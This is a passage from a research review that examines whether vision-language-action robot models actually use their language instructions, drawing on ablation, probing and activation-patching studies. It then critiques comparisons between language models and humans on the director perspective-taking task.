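| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene is ambiguous. Without an instruction, all four models with results for both suites did much better on Object than on Goal, which fits this claim. But the low scores on Goal were almost inevitable, because a model that doesn't know which of ten tasks to do can only guess, and would be right about one time in ten.

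The Object scores are therefore the best test of the claim, and they range from 96% to zero. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT can still work from the scene, but SmolVLA cannot. The difference doesn't seem to come from SmolVLA's design, because a version trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, completed 82% of easy tasks with an empty instruction and 85% with the correct one. π0.5 also fits the claim poorly, since it lost about two thirds of its successes on Object. The claim describes a tendency in most models, but how much a model needs the instruction also depends on the model and its training.

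A model may also fail on an empty instruction because its training data contained none. SmolVLA failed just as completely when the prompt was a single token or irrelevant text. It may need an instruction that resembles those in its training data to act at all, even if it doesn't use that instruction to choose an object. Success with an empty instruction shows that the scene was sufficient, but the model might still use an instruction when given one.

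### Giving the wrong instruction

A wrong instruction is more informative because it conflicts with the scene. When the instruction named the wrong object, X-VLA still completed the scene's usual task in 60% to 90% of attempts on Object, and GR00T N1.5 did so in 50%. On Goal, X-VLA did so in 4% to 10% of attempts and GR00T N1.5 in none. Both models therefore often followed the scene instead of the instruction, but only where the scene had a single usual task.

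π0.5 completed the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts when the instruction told it *not* to. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that it doesn't follow the meaning of instructions. But the instruction still named the task, so a model that used the names and missed the "not" would have done the same.

They also report that changing the object's name had no detectable effect on the final position of π0.5's hand. On the Object suite, final position is a poor measure of which object the model reached for, because the hand should end at the basket whichever object it picks up.

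### Evidence that the models encode the instruction

Grant and colleagues report that a linear probe identified the category of the prompt (such as correct, empty or negated) with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes language, although their detailed results give this figure only for π0.5 (99.3%). A probe can distinguish an empty prompt from a full sentence without any information about which object the sentence names, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the models encode the goal. A probe for the goal reached 76.4% in the vision-language part of π0.5.

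Their edits to activations are better evidence. In scenes with several possible tasks, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and then changed the activations at the filler tokens. These are the numbers of attempts, out of 150, in which π0.5 completed the chosen task.

| Input to π0.5 | Successes |
|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 139 |
| Filler | 12 |
| Filler, with average activations from the correct instruction | 137 |
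| Filler, with one direction added | 113 |
| Filler, with a random direction added | 6 |
| Filler, with the edit for another task | 2 |

The instruction's content is therefore in those activations, and π0.5 uses it to select a task. Suitable edits also worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not on OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues note that the edit supplies a goal where there was none, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

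They also copied activations in the action expert from one task into a run on another, and π0.5 followed the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. This result is less relevant here because the edit may simply have carried over the answer, as with Ding and Zhang's patch at the last layer. They copied the last two of the expert's 18 layers, which largely determine the output, and with the same random starting values, the copied activations reproduced the original movement exactly. On a real robot arm, π0.5 reached for a displaced object without the copied activations, but went to the object's old position with them.

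### Where the instruction affects the movement

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for the layers of the action expert where the instruction matters. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 using 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. They changed each instruction by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object absent from the scene, or deleting the text.

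For each change, they estimated how much restoring the original activations at one layer would affect the error, meaning the difference between the model's prediction and the demonstrated movement. Patching every layer separately takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used an approximation called attribution patching:

effect ≈ (original activations − changed activations) · gradient of the error.

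The gradient measures how quickly the error changes as each activation changes. They then checked selected layers with ordinary activation patching.

In GR00T N1.7, the instruction mattered mainly in the first third of the action expert's 32 layers, with peaks that followed the layers where the expert reads from the vision-language model. In π0.5, the approximation suggested that the instruction mattered mainly in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in both models. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had little more effect than using a synonym.

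The map of π0.5 is much less reliable than that of GR00T N1.7. The approximation's correlation with ordinary patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave opposite results on whether restoring the activations raised or lowered the error. Ordinary patching still confirmed that some early layers of π0.5 matter.

Wulff and Cangelosi see their results as confirming and extending the first study. They say it showed that these models are "effectively vision-only", which is hard to reconcile with π0.5's fall from 92.6% to 5.8% on Goal. Both studies find that the instruction affects what π0.5 does. But they measure different things, and an instruction can slightly alter the predicted movement without changing whether the robot completes the task. Similarly, context can shift a language model's logit margin without changing its answer.

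Neither result shows that π0.5 understands directions. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so if they changed "left" to "right" in an instruction and the model correctly turned right, its measured error would increase. They also ran no complete tasks. Their results on long LIBERO tasks may understate how much object names matter, because in the first study π0.5 completed 56.6% of the tasks in that suite with no instruction.

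### How training can make the instruction unnecessary

The usual explanation for ignored instructions is that the model learned a shortcut from its training recordings. If every recording of a scene shows the same task, the model can predict the movements from the scene alone and do well in training without learning to use the instruction.

*LangForce* (2026) reports a direct test of whether training data let a model succeed by following the scene and ignoring the instruction. A model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. The training and test scenes were very similar, so the instructions added little.

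Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, express the problem as a product of two terms:

P(movement | scene, instruction) ∝ P(movement | scene) × P(instruction | movement, scene).

The first term is what the scene alone suggests, and the second is how well the instruction fits each movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scene alone gives picking up the soup a probability of 0.98 and picking up the butter 0.02. An instruction to pick up the butter must then favor the butter by more than 49 to 1 to make it the likelier choice. If the instruction fits both movements equally well, it doesn't change the probabilities. If it favors the butter by 10 to 1, it makes the butter more likely than before, but still less likely than the soup. The robot picks up the soup in both cases.

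A learned shortcut and a failure to use the instruction are therefore compatible explanations. The shortcut explains how the failure arose, and it can leave the instruction either unused or outweighed by the scene.

Fang and colleagues tested the shortcut by giving models other feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. The results are averaged over four suites. The touch columns can add up to more than 100% because a robot can touch both objects.

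| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the usual object | Completed the request | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Whether a model touches the right object is a fairer measure of instruction following than whether it completes a new task, which may also require movements it never learned. In one suite, removing the usual object from the scene raised the average rate of touching the requested object from 39.0% to 64.4%. This supports the shortcut explanation, although some of the gain could come from having one fewer wrong object to touch.

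They also trained π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and few or none of the others. On four of the other tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration of each task and 22 with two. A little variety in training evidently helps, but the extra demonstrations also taught the robot how to perform these tasks, so the gain doesn't come only from following the instructions more closely.

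### Separating the scene from the instruction

If a robot goes to the soup's usual place after someone has moved the soup, it may be following the familiar scene and ignoring the instruction, or it may be using the word "soup" to recall where the soup used to be. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by also requesting a different object in an unchanged scene. A model that follows the scene should still go to the place of the object usually requested there. One that uses the instruction to recall a location should go to where the newly requested object stood in training, even if that object is now somewhere else.

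In tests of six models, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA moved the robot to the location of the scene's usual task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 moved it to where the requested object had been during training. These last three models often missed the object, but they did not ignore the instruction, because it changed where they moved the robot.

SmolVLA's result also helps explain why it fails completely with an empty prompt. It apparently needs an instruction to complete a task but makes little use of the object named in it. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies may have used different trained versions of the model.

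Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how π0.5 uses an instruction by blocking, one at a time, two routes from the instruction to the movement. In the first route, the parts of the model that process the image read the instruction, which lets them locate the named object, and the action expert then reads from them. In the second, the action expert reads the instruction directly. In 200 trials per condition with the requested object moved, π0.5 reached the object 29 times with both routes open, never with the image route blocked, and 64 times with the direct route blocked.

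The fall to zero could partly reflect general disruption, but disruption is unlikely to explain the rise to 64. π0.5 therefore seems to use the object's current position, but the direct route steers the arm toward the old position and usually has the stronger effect. In the terms used for the director task, the context influences the action but something else outweighs it. With objects in their usual places, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded when the direct route was blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

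The same wrong movement can have a different cause in another model. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object. Attention from the object's name to the image, which measures which parts of the image the model links to the name, didn't follow the object either. These results are consistent with π0 never encoding the object's new location, although attention is only indirect evidence of what a model encodes.

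Zhang, Li and colleagues then tried to correct π0.5 without retraining it. π0.5 builds each movement by repeatedly adjusting random numbers. If v is its normal adjustment, v₁ the adjustment with the image route blocked and v₂ the adjustment with the direct route blocked, they used

new adjustment = v + 5(v − v₁) − (v − v₂).

This strengthens the image route's contribution and removes the direct route's contribution. On the Object suite with moved objects, it raised the share of attempts in which the robot reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%.

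Fang and colleagues had proposed a simpler correction that strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. When the request was new, it raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues applied it to scenes with moved objects, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21. In most attempts, it closed its gripper on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

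## How far human and model results can be compared

Zhang and colleagues compared their nine models with groups of people on one measure, the share of correct lists of visible blocks minus the share of correct moves. The gap for the models was 0.59 (71.3% − 12.0%). They put it at about 0.44 for adults, 0.34 for autistic adults, and 0.59 to 0.72 for four groups aged 7 to 17. On this basis, they describe the models' errors as "like children rather than adults".

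### Where the human numbers come from

The human participants did not take a test with the same two questions as the models. The values for the four younger groups come from *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence* (Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore, 2010), in which 177 girls and women did a computer version of the director task. Where a study had published no gap, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed one from its accuracy on the closest equivalents of their two questions. They list the studies but not the two accuracies behind each value.

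Dumontheil and colleagues asked about visibility only before the task began. Each participant named one object that only she could see and one that she and the director could both see, and everyone answered correctly. If that counts as 100% accuracy, the gap equals the error rate, and a gap of 0.44 means that adults got about 44% of the critical instructions wrong. The paper shows its error rates only in a chart, so values read from it are approximate.

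The same calculation gives very different values for adults in other studies. It gives 0.17 for the first experiment with the candles, counting only objects that listeners moved, and 0.43 for the scripted online replication of the 2003 experiment. These two values differ by more than the values for adults and 14- to 17-year-olds in the comparison with models.

The differences between the human groups are also less certain than the list of values suggests. The 14- to 17-year-olds, whose value of 0.59 matches the models', made more errors than the adults, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The value of 0.34 for autistic adults comes from *Using theory of mind to represent and take part in social interactions* (Begeer, Malle and colleagues, 2010), which tested adolescents as well as adults. It reports that autistic participants and controls performed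 equally well in the communication game, so there is little reason to treat 0.34 and the controls' 0.43 as different profiles.

### Equal gaps from different errors

Even with perfect human data, the gap would be a poor basis for comparison, because very different results can produce the same gap. The 100% for adults' visibility answers in the first row of this table is an assumption.

| | Correct about what the director sees | Correct move | Gap |
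|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100% | About 56% | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 58% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 8% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 has almost the same gap as the adults, although it never made a correct move and usually got the visible blocks wrong. Seven of the nine models made no correct moves, so their gap equals their score on the visibility question, whereas the people's gap equals their error rate when moving objects. If a model became better at saying what the director sees but still moved the wrong block every time, its gap would grow and look more like that of younger people.

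Gemini 3.0 Pro made no errors and has a gap of 0. Zhang and colleagues match each model to the human group with the nearest gap, so they match Gemini to the autistic adults (0.34) rather than the other group (0.44), even though the autistic adults did make errors. Zhang and colleagues call this an artifact of relative distances. A model that answered every question wrongly would also have a gap of 0 and be matched to the autistic adults.

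The average gap of 0.59 also depends heavily on Gemini. The other eight models average 0.67, which matches the groups aged about 10 to 13 rather than the 14- to 17-year-olds.

Zhang and colleagues found that most models either always or almost never moved the right block, and that adding a fourth block made little difference. They interpret this as an all-or-nothing failure. Accuracy among Dumontheil and colleagues' participants varied without splitting them into those who could do the task and those who couldn't. But the scoring may explain part of this contrast, because Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt three times and kept the majority result. A model that was right in one run out of three in every scene would therefore score 0% instead of 33%. Guo and colleagues, who counted every reply, found intermediate rates of egocentric choices in several models.

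A more informative comparison would give people and models the same scenes, report their accuracies separately, and record which wrong objects each chose.

### What people and models are told

Dumontheil and colleagues showed participants an example of the shelves from the director's side. Listeners in the candle experiments also knew that hidden objects were not part of the game. Guo and colleagues' basic prompt doesn't specify whether hidden objects are excluded, so an egocentric choice is more clearly a mistake in the human task than under this prompt.

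Guo and colleagues' clarifying sentence largely removes this difference. With it, the six GPT models and Qwen3.8-27B chose the hidden block in at most 7.9% of replies, lower than most of the adult error rates. However, the models received the sentence in the same prompt as the request, while Dumontheil and colleagues' participants heard the explanation once and then had a few seconds to follow each of 64 instructions, only eight of which were critical. A fair comparison would give a model one explanation, a picture from the director's side, and then a similar series of instructions in one conversation.

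Dumontheil and colleagues' participants made far fewer errors in the version without a director, where a grey background marked the excluded slots. Models also improved when a sentence specified what the director's words referred to. This is one of the closer parallels between people and models, but it is not exact, because the models still had to work out which blocks the director could see. The participants also always did the version without a director second, so practice may have helped them.

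### What researchers can measure

Some listeners reached for the wrong candle but stopped before moving it, whereas a model that replies with a single number has no equivalent chance to correct itself. The table lists the closest model counterparts to what researchers measure in people.

| Measure in people | Closest counterpart in models | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for an object and then stopping | Choosing a block in a simulation that allows the model to put it back | It would be, but neither director-task study with blocks included this |
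| Looks at each object as the words arrive | Scores for each block after each word of the instruction | Potentially, if researchers can access the model's scores |
| Response time | Length of the reasoning | Only roughly, because developers' training and settings also determine length |
| Describing one's thoughts aloud | Reasoning text | Roughly, since neither is a complete record of how the choice came about |

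Symeonidou, Dumontheil and colleagues (2016), in *Development of online use of theory of mind during adolescence*, tracked the eyes of children, adolescents and adults during a computer version of the task. The usual logit margin is a poor match for such gaze data because it measures the model's preference only at the moment it answers.

Researchers could measure the model's preference before the phrase is complete. For "the small duck", they could stop the text after "small" and test whether the model already favors the duck when the large box is hidden from the speaker. The experiment with the ducks and boxes tested the same thing in people by tracking their eye movements.

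### Effortful correction and longer reasoning

On one account, people start from their own view and then correct it. This suggests an analogy with reasoning models, in which an immediate answer would correspond to the egocentric first impression and longer reasoning to the correction.

The existing results only partly fit this analogy. After the visibility question, Qwen usually worked out the director's view correctly in its reasoning, even when that reasoning led to an egocentric choice. More effort to work out her view would therefore not have corrected most of those choices.

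*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit in a different task, where 103 models had to work out how a string of characters looked to a monkey. In 75.88% of answers, the models gave the string as it appeared from the camera. A qualitative analysis of the reasoning that some models wrote out found that it often relied on the camera's view too. But that task requires mentally rotating the scene, so a model could fail it and still be able to identify which blocks a director can see.

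The analogy also assumes that effort is what limits people. Dumontheil and colleagues found that participants gave correct answers faster with a director than with the rule about grey slots, and that their speed with a director did not change with age. They suggest that older participants may be more inclined to consider the director's view, rather than quicker at doing so.

To test the analogy, researchers would have to vary how long a model reasons without mentioning visibility, and record which block it prefers at several points. If longer reasoning acts as correction, the preference should start at the hidden block and move to the visible one, and interrupting the reasoning should produce more egocentric choices. People would need a matching test with different deadlines. Finding only that choices improve with longer reasoning would not be enough to support the analogy, because the model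 might just be computing the scene more accurately.

### Anticipation without integration and encoding without use

In Barr's account, people expect the speaker to refer to shared objects but do not integrate common ground with the words they hear. This resembles a model that encodes the speaker's view without using it, except that listeners who look at shared objects before the instruction are already using what they know about the speaker.

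Anticipation can even shift a model's final answer without integration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the word "largest" the medium block scores 2 points higher than the large one if the speaker can't see the large block, and that the two score the same if she can. The word then adds 5 points to the large block's score in both scenes, so the large block ends up ahead by 3 in the first and by 5 in the second. The speaker's view changed the final margin, although the model interpreted "largest" the same way both times.

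Researchers would need to measure the scores just before and just after the word, in scenes that differ only in what the speaker sees. If the word changes the scores by the same amount in each scene, the model anticipates without integrating the speaker's view, whereas a change that depends on that view shows integration. Patching the encoded view before the word and again after it would help establish which of these effects the view causes.

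### Weighing perspectives and graded choice rates

The formula that gives weight w to the shared objects and 1 − w to the listener's own view can fit almost any rate of egocentric choices. GPT-6 Luna chose the hidden block in 37.3% of replies when it was not asked the visibility question. The formula matches this rate with w = 0.627 for the request "move the largest block", but the match is not evidence that the model weighs two perspectives.

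The same 37.3% could arise without any weight on the model's own view. The model might always choose the hidden block in some scenes and never in others, or it might read the request differently from one reply to the next. The figure could also come from mistakes about visibility, as many of Qwen's egocentric choices apparently did when it wasn't asked the visibility question.

A weight becomes informative if researchers estimate it from one request and use it to predict choices for another. With w = 0.627 and three blocks, the formula predicts that a model asked to "move the block" will choose the hidden block in about 12% of replies (0.373/3) and each visible block in about 44%. The model would also have to show intermediate preferences within individual scenes, since an average over scenes can look intermediate even when the preference in each scene is all-or-nothing. The same test would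 work for people, who also vary between individuals and items.

### Beliefs about the partner

Human results also depend on who people think they are working with. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, had participants follow a partner's recorded requests, such as "Give me the stapler on the right". Two identical staplers lay on a table, and on half of the critical trials the partner sat on the opposite side, so "right" could mean the participant's right or the partner's. Some participants believed the partner was a person, and others believed it was a computer program.

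The first experiment used left and right, and the second used front and back. In the third, every participant had a computer partner that seemed either modern and capable or old-fashioned and limited. The table shows how many participants consistently chose from one view when the two views differed. The rest did not consistently choose from either view.

| Experiment | Partner | Own view | Partner's view |
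|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Person | 81% | 13% |
| Left and right | Computer | 89% | 9% |
| Front and back | Person | 8% | 86% |
| Front and back | Computer | 31% | 64% |
| Third experiment | "Basic" computer | 38% | 22% |
| Third experiment | "Modern" computer | 56% | 12% |

People were more egocentric with a computer than with a person, and more egocentric with a modern computer than with a basic one. The difference in the first pair of rows is small and only marginally significant. The 56% in the last row is slightly uncertain because the counts printed beside it give 60%.

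Duran and colleagues had found the opposite in 2011. More people in their study took the partner's view when they believed the partner was a computer. Loy and Demberg suggest that people now expect more of computers and leave more of the work to them. Their third experiment supports the idea that perceived ability matters, but it can't show that expectations have changed since 2011. Their first two experiments also differed from Duran and colleagues' study by testing left–right and front–back requests separately, and the type of request had a larger effect than the type of partner.

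These choices are not errors in the way that reaching for the hidden candle is, because the partner could sensibly have meant either stapler. Still, the results make it hard to give a single human rate of egocentric choices. Listeners in the candle experiments followed instructions from a person they could see, while Dumontheil and colleagues' participants followed instructions from a drawn figure with a recorded voice.

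A comparison between people and models should therefore describe the director to both in the same way. Researchers could tell each group that the director is a person, a simple program or a capable AI system, and test whether the description changes both groups' choices in the same direction. Among experiments on models, Bila and colleagues' block-building experiment comes closest to this, but it varied the speaker's behavior, not the description of her abilities.

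### Asking people what the director sees

In Guo and colleagues' scenes, asking what the director could see made most GPT models choose the hidden block more often. Guo and colleagues write that it remains open whether the question would also change people's choices. Dumontheil and colleagues asked every participant about visibility, so their results can't show whether asking makes a difference. They also asked only once, before the task, whereas the models received the question with each request.

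There is some reason to expect an effect in people. Guo and colleagues cite research in which asking people whether they would do something changed what they later did. They also cite the survey results on which they base their explanation. But neither kind of study involved a listener choosing between objects.

A direct test would assign people at random to one of three groups. Before each critical instruction, the first group would say which objects the director can see, the second would count the objects, and the third would answer no question. The first group should make the most egocentric choices if people read the request as the models seem to, and the fewest if the question mainly reminds them of the director's view.
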